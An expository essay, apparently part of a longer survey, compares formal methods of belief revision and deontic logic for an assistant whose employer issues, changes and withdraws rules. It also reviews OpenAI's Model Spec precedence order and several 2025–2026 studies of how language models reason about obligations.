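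Stalnaker's *Iterated Belief Revision* (2008) criticizes several proposed constraints and argues that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing information about one's sources. The office example supports this, because a ranking of worlds after "reply and open a file" is the same whether the employer wanted the file only to store the reply or wanted two separate jobs done. If the file was only for the reply, withdrawing the instruction to reply should also withdraw the instruction to open a file. If the jobs were separate, the instruction to open a file should stand.

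A defender of C2 can answer that the example leaves out information the theory needs. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) make this kind of reply to one purported counterexample in *When is an example a counterexample?*, attributing it to applying the theory in too little detail. Here, we could enter "reply" and "open a file" as separate instructions. "Do not reply" then contradicts only the first, and C2 no longer requires the assistant to ignore the order about the file. This is a fair defence, but it requires somebody to divide the employer's sentences correctly before revision begins.

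### The independence postulate

Natural revision can discard an earlier instruction even when the new one is unrelated to it. In Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example, you see what looks like a bird, and when it comes closer you see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it isn't a bird. Natural revision makes you give up the belief that it is red, although the expert didn't mention colour.

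The office table shows the same fault. After the commands "reply" and "open a file", natural revision ranks "file only" and "neither" equally. If the employer then says "do not reply", the assistant has no reason to open the file. Lexicographic and restrained revision both rank "file only" higher, so the assistant opens it.

Booth and Meyer, and independently Jin and Thielscher, propose a postulate that rules out natural revision:

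If ¬α ∉ B(E \* β), then α ∈ B(E \* α \* β).

Jin and Thielscher's independence postulate requires α to survive when β arrives just after it, provided that β alone would not have excluded α. After revision by α, an α-world that ranked at least as high as a ¬α-world must rank strictly higher. Independence is stronger than C3 and C4 combined. Both lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy it, and restrained revision changes the ordering least among methods that satisfy independence, C1, C2 and the AGM postulates.

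Independence doesn't answer the objection to C2, though. "Do not reply" rules out "reply and open a file", so the independence postulate's condition isn't met and the whole merged instruction is still lost. Aravanis also reports that independence is inconsistent with Parikh's relevance postulate.

*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and independence to several agents who have beliefs about each other. It finds that full meet revision, which puts min(A) at the top and treats everything else as equal, fails the second postulate in this setting, as it does for a single agent. One half of the postulate still holds, so an earlier belief that a later one contradicts never adds anything to the final beliefs. However, receiving the earlier belief can cause other beliefs to be lost.

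### What some methods can never do

Although postulates restrict individual changes, Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, asks which orderings of worlds a method can reach through a series of changes. Starting from complete ignorance, lexicographic revision can reach every ordering, but it can't make two worlds equal once it has ranked one above the other. Full meet revision can make them equal, though unlike lexicographic revision, it can't reverse a whole ordering.

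An employer who has spent weeks favouring one client and now wants to treat two clients alike cannot do so through any series of lexicographic revisions. The employer has to withdraw the earlier instructions or use another method, such as severe revision, which can reach any ordering except the one where all worlds are equal.

No revision method can return to the ordering that ranks all worlds equally, because every new instruction favours some worlds over others. To follow "Forget everything I have told you", the assistant therefore needs an operation for removing instructions that is separate from revision.

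### What the assistant has to store

Recording the ordering itself soon becomes impractical. With 20 independent yes-or-no tasks there are 1,048,576 worlds. Liberatore (2023), in *Representing states in iterated belief revision*, compares four ways to store an ordering:

- a list of all the comparisons between worlds
- a sequence of formulas, one for each class of equally good worlds
- a history of natural revisions
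- a history of lexicographic revisions

Lists of class formulas, histories of natural revisions and histories of lexicographic revisions can each represent every ordering, but lexicographic histories are the most compact. Twenty lexicographic instructions, one for each task, put each of the 2^20 worlds in a separate class. A sequence of m class formulas or m natural revisions can produce at most m + 1 classes, so either would need over a million entries to represent the same ordering. Translating either of them into a lexicographic history never causes such growth.

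Lexicographic histories also make it easy to compare two worlds. You check which one obeys the newest instruction, and go back to older ones only if there is a tie. Liberatore proves that comparing two worlds under natural or restrained revision is at least as hard as checking that one logical formula can be satisfied and another can't. But working out which duties follow is equally hard in the worst case for all of these methods.

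A history still gets longer with every instruction, so the assistant may want to delete old entries. A revision is redundant if removing it leaves the final ordering unchanged. *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which the oldest revision is redundant in a series of lexicographic revisions that starts from complete ignorance. With only two revisions, the older one is redundant exactly when it is impossible to obey, impossible to disobey, equivalent to the newer one, or equivalent to the newer one's negation.

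If the employer says "reply" and then "do not reply", the assistant can delete "reply" without affecting its response to any later revision. In a longer series, the oldest instruction is redundant if every possible combination of obeying and disobeying the later instructions settles whether the assistant obeys the oldest one.

For example, suppose "reply" comes first, followed by "open a file" and then "reply if and only if you open a file". Once you know whether the assistant obeyed each of the last two, you know whether it replied, so "reply" is redundant. In the series that ends with "not both", "reply" isn't. If the employer in that series later says "don't open the file after all", the old instruction to reply is the assistant's only reason to do so.

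Checking whether an instruction is redundant is coNP-complete, even for two revisions. A counterexample is easy to verify, but no known method settles every case quickly. Liberatore notes that modern solvers can often handle large problems of this kind. The check is harder still if a history mixes different revision methods. Once an instruction is redundant in a lexicographic history, though, further revisions can't make it matter again.

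That guarantee covers adding instructions but not withdrawing them. If the assistant deletes "reply" because "do not reply" followed, and the employer then withdraws "do not reply", no record of the original order remains. The assistant also can't show later that it had been told to reply. An employer who sometimes withdraws instructions therefore has a good reason to keep the redundant ones.

### Commands as changes to a model

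The methods so far were designed for beliefs, but Tomoyuki Yamada starts from commands. *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations* combines a deontic logic for several agents with a language for describing what holds before and after somebody issues a command. Yamada (2007) takes the idea from logics of public announcements, in which a truthful announcement changes what people know, and applies it to commands, which change what people ought to do.

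The formula [!ₐp]Oₐp means that after somebody commands agent a to bring about p, a ought to bring about p. In general, [!ₐp]q is true in a model if q is true in the model that the command produces. The command removes a's links to acceptable worlds where p is false, but those worlds remain possible. If your boss tells you to open the window on a hot day, you can still turn on the air conditioner instead, but you would now be neglecting your duty.

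Removing links works like the intersection in Lewis's game and has the same weakness when commands conflict. The commands "reply", "open a file" and "not both" together leave the assistant with no acceptable worlds, so everything becomes obligatory. *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences* labels each obligation with the authority that imposed it.

The logic in that 2009 paper can therefore keep orders from two employers apart, but the labels don't separate three orders from the same employer.

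In *On the Two Faces of Deontics* (2011), Johan van Benthem, Davide Grossi and Fenrong Liu avoid this problem by ranking worlds instead of removing them. They pair an ordering of worlds from better to worse with a priority order on properties, which they describe as a "law" that states a standard of behaviour. In the simplest case, the law is a list. To compare two worlds, you find the first property on the list that only one of them has, and the world that has it is better.

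Lexicographic revision puts each new instruction at the top of such a list, but the employer can also put it lower down. With the list "not both", "reply", "open a file", the assistant replies and leaves the file alone. If the last two are swapped, it opens the file and doesn't reply. The employer can therefore settle the question that divided the revision methods by choosing where to insert "open a file", and can change that choice later.

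*Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses this framework to separate two reasons why duties change. One is new information, for instance that the client has already had an answer by phone, which can change which worlds the assistant has to consider. The other is a normative event, such as a new order, which changes how those worlds compare. *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, by van Benthem and Liu, also studies how such changes interact with knowledge and belief.

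### Revising and updating

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* distinguishes two ways of changing beliefs in response to new information. You revise your beliefs when you learn more about a situation that hasn't changed, and you update them when the situation changes.

Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of two clients, Xu and Young, has had a reply, but not which one.

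- The assistant finds a copy of an earlier reply to Xu. This is a revision, so it can conclude that Young has had no reply.
- A colleague now makes sure that Xu has a reply, writing one if necessary. This is an update. If Xu already had one, nothing changes and Young is still waiting. If Young had the earlier reply, both clients have now had one. The assistant therefore still can't say whether Young is waiting.

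In both cases the new fact, "Xu has had a reply", is compatible with what the assistant knew. Revision simply adds a compatible fact to the old beliefs. Update applies the change to each world that might be the actual one and collects the results.

An assistant usually needs both operations. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) covers alternating actions and observations, and shows that its way of combining them always satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for revision. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) examines the same postulates for repeated updates.

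The distinction also applies to the assistant's beliefs about its instructions. Suppose it remembers that the employer asked it to copy either the lawyer or the accountant, but not both, on every contract, and it has forgotten which. The employer says, "You have to copy the lawyer." If this is a reminder, the assistant should revise its beliefs and conclude that it has no instruction to copy the accountant. If it is a new order, the assistant should update its beliefs, and an old instruction to copy the accountant may still be in force.

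## Is it better to block, re-rank or rewrite a rule?

Maranhão and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant can record the same change to its rules. In their example, a code forbids abortion without exception, and an authority wants to permit it after sexual abuse.

- *Blocking* leaves the ban in the code and adds a defeater, in this case a rule that the ban doesn't apply after sexual abuse.
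- *Re-ranking* assumes that the code contains a general permission as well as the ban. The authority declares that the permission prevails after sexual abuse.
- *Rewriting* replaces the ban with two narrower rules. One forbids abortion where there was no sexual abuse, and the other permits it where there was.

All three end the prohibition after sexual abuse. Their differences matter more when one change follows another.

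### A week of instructions

Suppose that R2 ranks above R1 at the start of a new week, and that rules can chain.

- Monday: a client writes about a contract. The assistant follows R2 and doesn't reply.
- Tuesday: the employer says, "You needn't answer clients this Friday."
- Wednesday: the employer drops R2.
- Thursday: the employer says, "A client's message is no reason to copy the lawyer."
- Friday: a client writes about a contract. That evening, the employer restores R2.

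If the employer meant to end R2 from Wednesday onwards without cancelling its past effects, the sensible results are fairly clear. When the client writes on Friday, the assistant may reply or not, must open a file and doesn't have to copy the lawyer. Monday's reply is not overdue.

### Blocking

Tuesday's instruction is easy to record. A defeater that applies only this Friday can block R1's duty to reply without forbidding a reply.

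Wednesday's is harder. The assistant could add a defeater against R2's conclusion, which would end the duty not to reply. But R2 would still outrank R1, and a defeater can't override R2 so that R1 takes effect. If a client wrote about a contract on Wednesday afternoon, the assistant would have no duty to reply or not to reply, although R1 should apply again. The assistant therefore needs a meta-rule that switches off R2 itself, like the one about the abortion ban.

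On Thursday the assistant can add a defeater against copying the lawyer that applies whenever a client has written. This may block too much. If the assistant also has to open a file for an audit that day, R4 should still require a copy for that file, but the defeater blocks R4 in that case too.

With these additions, Friday's results are right. Monday's are also right, provided the block on R2 has a starting date. Without one, R2 appears to have been blocked on Monday, so the reply is overdue under R1.

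To restore R2, the assistant only has to end the block, because R2 and its rank are still on record. It should give the block an end date rather than delete it. Otherwise R2 will seem to have been in force all week, and an assistant that answered Friday's letter at noon will seem to have broken it.

### Re-ranking

Re-ranking the four office rules can't carry out any of the three instructions properly:

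- On Tuesday, the only rule against replying is R2, which covers only contracts. A client who asks about parking on Friday must still get an answer.
- On Wednesday, the employer can put R1 above R2, which settles the matter for clients. But if a supplier writes about a contract, nothing opposes R2, so the assistant still can't reply that day.
- On Thursday, no rule opposes opening a file or copying the lawyer, so both duties remain under every ranking.

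Re-ranking is more effective when rules conflict. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* proves that whenever a chain of rules supports a conclusion, some ranking of the rules will establish it, unless the support depends on a contradiction.

If the assistant has only the four office rules, it must reply and copy the lawyer on Friday, contrary to what the employer said on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant could leave R1 and R2 unranked for the day, so that neither overrides the other. That would give the right answer for this letter but the wrong one for a letter about parking.

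The method works better if the rulebook also contains three permissions: to leave clients unanswered, to reply the same day, and not to copy the lawyer. Each first ranks below the rule it opposes and moves above it when the employer's instructions require it. In the abortion example, the general permission comes from moral or constitutional values, but the employer never issued these three, so the assistant would have to invent them.

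If the assistant records the date of each ranking, Monday's reply isn't overdue. Restoring R2 is still only partly solved, because its text remains but the current ranking doesn't show its earlier position.

### Rewriting

On Tuesday R1 becomes "if a client writes and it is not this Friday, reply that day". On Wednesday the assistant deletes R2. Thursday's instruction again leaves a choice between R3 and R4. If the assistant deletes R3, it won't have to open a file on Friday. If it narrows R4 to files opened when no client has written, all of Friday's results are right.

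Monday's reply seems overdue if the assistant checks it against the current list, which no longer contains R2. Maranhão and colleagues note that rules in this approach don't include their rank or the period in which they apply, although one can add both.

The assistant can't restore R2 from the current list either. It must find an old copy or ask the employer for the wording, and must also find out whether R2 should again rank above R1.

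| | Block | Re-rank the issued rules | Re-rank with added permissions | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a reply due on Friday? | no | yes | no | no |
| Is a file due on Friday? | yes | yes | yes | yes, if R3 stays |
| Is a copy to the lawyer due on Friday? | no | yes | no | no |
| Is Monday's reply overdue? | no, if the block has a starting date | no, if rankings have dates | no, if rankings have dates | yes by the current list, no by Monday's |
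| Can the assistant restore R2 without a stored history? | yes | only if it knows the old rank | only if it knows the old ranks | no |

### What the employer didn't say

All three methods need to know whether Wednesday's instruction also applied to Monday. Each also needs information of its own:

- Blocking needs the dates of each block and its strength against other rules. If another rule requires same-day replies to urgent letters, the assistant must know whether Tuesday's permission covers those too.
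- Re-ranking needs opposing rules, their order, and the days or cases in which that order holds.
- Rewriting needs the exact new condition of each rule, and a decision about which rule to change on Thursday.

Blocking lets the assistant postpone that last decision, because it can stop the duty to copy the lawyer without changing R3 or R4. But blocking still assumes that the employer wants the file opened.

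### Alchourrón's objection

Carlos Alchourrón, who helped to found the rewriting approach, thought that defeasible logics hide a change of premises. Maranhão (2006), in *Why Was Alchourrón Afraid of Snakes?*, traces his objection partly to an example of Risto Hilpinen's. (The "snake" is the wavy symbol for a consequence relation in which new premises can remove old conclusions.)

In the example, one norm says that murderers ought to be punished, and another says that minors ought not to be. Hilpinen thought both could stay as they were, since they clash only when a minor commits murder. Alchourrón disagreed, arguing that a judge who spares the minor is using a different code, in which the first norm covers only murderers who aren't minors. The judge could have put the exception in the second norm instead, so logic didn't settle the choice.

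Alchourrón wasn't objecting to the conclusions that defeasible logics produce. He even defined a defeasible conditional himself:

a > b means f(a) ⇒ b

Here ⇒ is a strict conditional, which has no exceptions, and f(a) combines a with its unstated assumptions. For example, "birds fly" becomes "birds that are not penguins fly". Alchourrón showed that you can get the same results by revising the premises and then using ordinary logic. He therefore concluded that "there is no need for a logic of defeasible norms".

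Alchourrón also argued that making rules defeasible gives up too many inferences. If contracts can defeat R1, you can't infer a duty to reply from the fact that a client has written alone, because that inference would also hold when the letter concerns a contract. He thought one well-known system lost too much by abandoning such inferences, because in it the two norms about murder don't even imply that adult murderers ought to be punished.

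Aleksander Peczenik argued that AGM theory can't account for the weighing of reasons in law. David Makinson wrote that he could never persuade Alchourrón, his co-author, to trust these logics.

### Finding an exception or making one

Alchourrón didn't think anyone could write down every exception to a rule. *Sobre derecho y lógica* (Alchourrón 2000) proposes a test for unstated ones. A circumstance is an implicit exception if the person who issued the rule would have made an exception for it had they considered it. It is not an exception if they would have refused, and the matter is undetermined if they were not disposed either way.

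He applies the test to *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*. A statute prohibited helping foreigners immigrate under a contract to work, but the US Supreme Court made an exception for a British pastor hired by a church. If the legislature would have made the same exception, the Court applied the existing norm. If the legislature had no disposition either way, the Court added to the norm, and if the legislature would have refused, the Court contradicted it.

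The same test helps with rewriting an employer's rules. If a client's mail program sends an automatic holiday notice, the employer would surely exempt it from R1, so adding the exemption changes only the wording. Adding an exception for contracts may change the rule itself. The revised text doesn't show whether an exception was already implicit in the rule or is new, so the assistant should record which it is. Asking an employer is also easier than reconstructing what a legislature would have wanted.

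Hidden exceptions can also conceal gaps in a code, as Navarro and Rodríguez (2000) point out in *Derrotabilidad y sistematización de normas jurídicas*. Suppose a code requires an action when p and q hold, and forbids it when p holds without q. Someone who knows only p can't tell whether the action is required or forbidden, and a defeasible rule that mentions only p can hide this.

The gap matters when the assistant knows that a client has written but not what about. If R1 includes the contract exception, the assistant can't tell whether a reply is due. If R1 is a default, it can provisionally plan to reply, which seems useful. Maranhão explains that Alchourrón would treat this as a problem of applying a rule with incomplete facts, not as a reason to leave the rule itself incomplete.

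### Keeping the issued rules intact

The best defence of re-ranking is that people who use rules often have no authority to rewrite them, but can still argue about which one prevails. In an example from *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis ask for in vitro fertilization to have a healthy child. An Italian court ranks a statute restricting the treatment to cases of sterility above standard medical practice. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking, which changes the outcome of the case without changing the rules.

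If an assistant records "R2 ranks above R1", the employer can still read both rules as issued and correct the ranking. The ranking makes the choice explicit, so Alchourrón's charge of concealment is weaker against it than against a logic that leaves its preferences unstated.

Rewriting can hide the choice too. Maranhão concedes that the interpreter's contribution is invisible in the revised norms and appears only when we examine how they were revised. Someone reading a norm about "murderers who are not minors" can't tell that a judge added the last four words without seeing the earlier version.

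But the defence works only when a change concerns which rule prevails. The week's other instructions required three invented permissions, and an employer who found these in the rulebook could reasonably object that nobody had issued them.

Maranhão and colleagues think the best approach depends on what we want to represent. Blocking suits changes to a rule's effects, rewriting suits changes to which rules belong to the system, and re-ranking suits principles that stay in force and must be weighed against each other. The approaches are less distinct formally, since any defeasible theory with defeaters has an equivalent without them.

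In the office example, I would use all three methods. I would rank R1 and R2, and record Tuesday's permission as a one-day block. For Wednesday, a dated block on R2 seems safer than deleting it, because the employer wanted the rule back two days later. Thursday's instruction calls for rewriting R3 or R4, but only after the employer has said whether clients should still get a file.

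## How well do language models apply and update rules?

An assistant can block, re-rank or rewrite a rule only if it recognizes the rule and understands what follows from it. Many AI assistants do this with a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and reads instructions in ordinary English rather than a formal language. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes the order of precedence its models should follow when instructions conflict. Other researchers have tested how well models reason about duties.

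### OpenAI's order of precedence

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the edition of October 27, 2025, every instruction has one of five levels of authority:

1. *Root*: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override.
2. *System*: other rules from OpenAI, which it can change through messages to the model.
3. *Developer*: instructions from customers who build applications on the models.
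4. *User*: instructions from the person using the product.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that even the context can override. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

Quoted text and the output of tools have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

For each request, the model should collect every instruction that might be relevant. It should then set aside any that conflict with an applicable higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has superseded, or that look like mistakes, and follow the rest.

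This applies *lex superior* and then *lex posterior*, an order that Maranhão and colleagues consider clear in law. The test for an applicable instruction doesn't include *lex specialis*. Suppose a user bans same-day replies about contracts in January and says in March, "If a client writes, reply that day." When a client writes about a contract, the March instruction contradicts the January one, so the model should reply according to the test's wording. But OpenAI also tells the model to respect the intent behind instructions, which could favour keeping the January ban as an exception.

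A later instruction supersedes an earlier one if it "contradicts it, overrides it, or otherwise makes it irrelevant". This criterion is broader than that of AGM revision, which always keeps items compatible with the new one. If the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should assume the earlier context still matters where that is plausible, given factors such as the time between messages.

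This is a form of blocking, because the model handles each request separately and doesn't apply instructions that are irrelevant to that request. The January and March instructions both remain in the conversation, and either can apply to the next letter. However, a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The software then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. A standing rule could be lost this way without anyone cancelling it.

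When two root-level principles conflict, the model "should default to inaction". Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, so a model that does nothing usually obeys them all. Inaction would be a poor policy for two commands that both require action.

Suppose a developer forbids replies in Latin, and a user asks for replies in French and later for replies in Latin. The request for Latin conflicts with the developer's rule, so it isn't applicable. It is unclear whether the model should then go back to French. OpenAI lets a higher-level instruction override a lower one only if the higher-level one is itself applicable, but doesn't state this condition for a later instruction that supersedes an earlier one. Read literally, this means the request for Latin cancels the request for French even though the model isn't allowed to reply in Latin. Formal argumentation would restore the request for French,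 because the developer's rule defeats the only argument against it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI concedes that its released models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

### Priorities that depend on context

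Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe a user who asks for a summary of the morning's emails and says it must omit the senders' names for privacy. After reading the summary, the user asks who sent the email about a project deadline. Tang and colleagues call this a direct conflict between a persistent rule and an immediate request.

Under OpenAI's order of precedence, the later request prevails, so the model should name the sender. But the requests may not conflict, because the user banned names from the summary, and the answer to a separate question isn't a summary. The model should name the sender on either reading. If a developer had issued the ban, however, it would override the user's question only if it covered the whole conversation rather than just summaries.

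To represent such choices, Tang and colleagues draw a priority graph, whose nodes are instructions and values. In a context C, an arrow runs from A₁ to A₂ if

M(D, A₁, C) > M(D, A₂, C)

Here D is the model's decision when it has to choose between the two, and M measures how far that decision favours each. M is left unspecified and could be a probability or a more complex score. The context includes the user, the earlier conversation, the date and any information from tools, so creativity may rank above factual accuracy when the user is writing fiction but not when doing research.

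Horty's ranking of defaults specifies which rule should prevail, whereas an arrow in the priority graph records only which one does prevail in the model's output. The graph can therefore contain cycles. The model resolves each pair separately, so it may favour A₁ over A₂, A₂ over A₃, and A₃ over A₁, which would be impossible if every instruction had one fixed score. A method that starts with the highest-ranked rule can't be applied to such a cycle, because each rule in it is outranked by another.

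A ranking can change with the context without being faulty. Queensland's water restrictions ranked a permission above a ban on some days and below it on others, and residents could look up which days. A language model's users have no such schedule, because nobody has written down when the model's priorities change. How serious this is depends on how often the priorities change, but Tang and colleagues make a conceptual argument and offer no measurements.

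### Simple inferences about duties

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models could tell valid inferences about duties from invalid ones. They compared the results with those for similar inferences about knowledge, which use "it is certain that" and "it is possible that" in place of "must" and "may". Each problem had one or two premises. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best on duties. The table shows its percentage of correct answers, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

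| Problems | Duties, no examples | Duties, with examples | Knowledge, no examples | Knowledge, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One premise | 84.2 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| Two premises | 78.3 | 92.3 | 62.9 | 84.0 |

Psychologists often find that people reason more easily about duties than about facts. Without examples, GPT-4o showed this difference only on problems with two premises. It showed the difference more widely when given examples, but these included one for each pattern of inference, so Ozeki and colleagues warn that the improvement may come from matching surface patterns.

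Three kinds of error would matter in an assistant that has to follow rules. One concerns the step from "you must" to "you may", which is axiom D of standard deontic logic. Most of the models often rejected this step, yet they tended to accept the logically equivalent step from "you may not" to "it is not the case that you must". The wording of the problems partly explains this. For example, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "people must look after their health" to the conclusion that they "can choose to" do so. Many English speakers would reject it too, because "can choose to" suggests that looking after one's health is optional.

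The models also tended to accept the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error, although standard deontic logic allows it. A model that accepts this inference and also reasons as in the Smith argument could derive a duty to shred the client's papers from two conflicting orders about a reply.

GPT-4o did particularly badly on a third pattern. For example, if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments, but she isn't a first-year student. It would be a mistake to conclude that she needn't submit assignments, because another rule may require it. An assistant that makes this mistake when a rule is cancelled will drop a duty that a second rule still imposes.

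With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly answered 94.0% of one-premise problems about duties when the sentences agreed with common sense, and 72.3% when they contradicted it, as "It is not obligatory to care for your children" does. Employers' rules are often arbitrary, so a model's performance on familiar duties may overstate how well it would reason about those rules.

### Which sentences state a rule?

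An assistant has to recognize a rule before it can apply it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took 445 items from a dataset about duties and 445 from a dataset of everyday situations that they treated as involving no obligation. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", first as written and then with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" added. The table shows the percentage of yes answers.

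| Model | Duties, no keyword | Duties, keyword | Everyday, no keyword | Everyday, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 99 | 4 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 6 | 93 | 1 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 98 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| Gemma, 9B | 90 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
| Qwen, 7B | 39 | 97 | 2 | 88 |

GPT-4o's answers depended almost entirely on whether a keyword was present. Two much smaller models, Llama 8B and Gemma, distinguished duties from everyday situations well only when no keyword was present. Park and colleagues summarize their finding as models judging over 90% of everyday cases obligatory, but only the two GPT-4o models reach that figure in this comparison.

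People also respond to the keywords, though less strongly than GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding a keyword to everyday sentences raised the average human rating from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

The models' answers are partly defensible, since a linguist might well call any sentence with "must" deontic, whether or not it states a real duty. Park and colleagues therefore also asked whether a sentence expressed an obligation and whether it required compliance in all cases, and the effect persisted.

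Both errors would be serious in an office. "You should try the new café" could be treated as a standing rule, while "clients get their answers the same day" could be left out because it has no keyword.

### Applying a long rulebook

Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) used newer models and harder problems in *DAR*. They gave nine models questions about US federal tax, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees, along with the rules needed to answer them. In one condition, the prompt contained the full text of the rules. In another, the text was in a separate file, which the model could search with ordinary computer commands through a harness, a program that lets a model use tools and returns the results.

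The table shows accuracy for seven of the models at calculating tax, with the best harness for the GPT models, Terminus-KIRA.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Rules in a searchable file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4% | 22.9% |

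Dou and colleagues conclude that harnesses help the strongest commercial models and harm open-source ones, but their figures for tax calculations don't fully support this. Two open-source models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.5-397B, improved, and Qwen3.5-397B got the highest score in the table. The other four open-source models got worse, but slowness may explain some of the decline, since about a quarter of all open-source trials with this harness ran past the ten-minute limit and counted as wrong.

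The harness didn't help with everything. On yes-or-no tax questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.597 out of 1 with the rules in the prompt and 0.569 with Terminus-KIRA. Dou and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to none, so both might do considerably better at a higher setting.

These scores suggest that how an assistant stores its rules matters, though companies have since released stronger models that may do better. An assistant with years of stored instructions would probably also have to search them, and a model that finds R1 but not R2 will send a reply it should have held back.

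### Turning answers into formulas

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers. They wrote four moral scenarios, such as whether to tell a dying mother with dementia that her husband is dead. For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the style of each of three ethical theories, and they gave all 36 prompts to three models. Other language models and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic. The researchers then compared each pair of answers that a model gave for the same scenario and theory.

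Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate comes from the dementia scenario with questions about duty, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Their tables add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

Some of these conflicts may come from the translation. One of Llama's answers makes the moral correctness of the choice depend on motives and consequences, and another makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm. In symbols, these become

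M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

where M stands for the moral correctness of the choice, B for a basis in motives and consequences, W for weighing honesty against harm, and E for considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues infer B ↔ O(W ∧ E) and object that it equates a fact with an obligation. That may be odd, but it isn't a contradiction, because all three formulas can be true together.

In another example, a model's answer describes spreading a library's funds evenly as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". The translation turns this into an obligation, which conflicts with a second answer that funding the busiest branches could also be justified. Translating the first answer as a permission would have made the two compatible, since a manager may be permitted to do either.

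The three models were also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Despite its date, the study is weak evidence about the models companies offered in 2026. It is better evidence of how much the results depend on the person or program that writes the formulas.

### Choosing the logic that checks a model

Translation can also help a model correct itself. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined language models with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and varied the logic in which it checked them:

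1. The model translates some premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows into formulas.
2. The system checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises and explanation don't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the model sees which step failed and revises the explanation, up to three times.

Of the 103 cases, 47 were about medical ethics. In one of these, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment. Respect for autonomy is a reason not to treat, but the patient isn't competent to decide, so this reason is undercut and the reason to treat remains.

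Farjami and colleagues compared first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of duty, with three deontic logics. The best result was 80 of 103 cases (77.67%), for GPT-4o with KD, which is essentially standard deontic logic. First-order logic did best on commonsense problems but worst overall, partly because it can't derive "you may" from "you must" unless someone adds that step as a premise. The other two deontic logics can express contrary-to-duty rules, but the models made more mistakes writing formulas in them.

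How well KD works depends on the kind of problem. In the medical case, the explanation makes clear which reason is overridden, so the logic has only one duty to handle. If an employer's orders produce both a duty to reply and a duty not to, axiom D makes them contradictory, and the check in step 2 would reject them before any proof began. That would reveal the conflict, but the system couldn't then prove that the assistant must open a file.

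A proof also shows only that the conclusion follows from the formulas. If the model has translated R4 as a rule about files that are already open, but the employer meant files that are to be opened, Isabelle can't detect the mistake.

### Testing a change of rules

The rules stay the same throughout each of these experiments, so a model could do well on all of them and still handle a cancelled rule badly.

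To test this with the office rules, a tester can give a model R1 to R4 and then say, "You needn't copy the lawyer any more just because a client has written." If a client now asks about parking, the model should still require a same-day reply but not a copy to the lawyer. To find out what the model has done with R3 and R4, the tester can also ask whether the client's letter requires a file, and whether the lawyer gets a copy when the assistant has to open a file for an audit and no client has written.

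| File for the client? | Copy for the audit file? | What the model has changed |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | removed R4 |
| no | yes | removed R3 |
| yes | yes | narrowed R4 |
| no | no | removed both, which is more than necessary |

The employer's sentence allows any of the first three of these results, so a test with a single correct answer would wrongly penalize some of them. A model that asks the employer about the file should also get credit. The questions have to come in the same conversation, because a model that answers each one separately could remove R3 for one answer and R4 for the next.

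The tester could then restore the duty to copy the lawyer and ask about the audit file again. A model that had removed R4 should also go back to copying the lawyer on the audit file, if the tester has said that the employer wants the old rules back rather than a new rule about clients.
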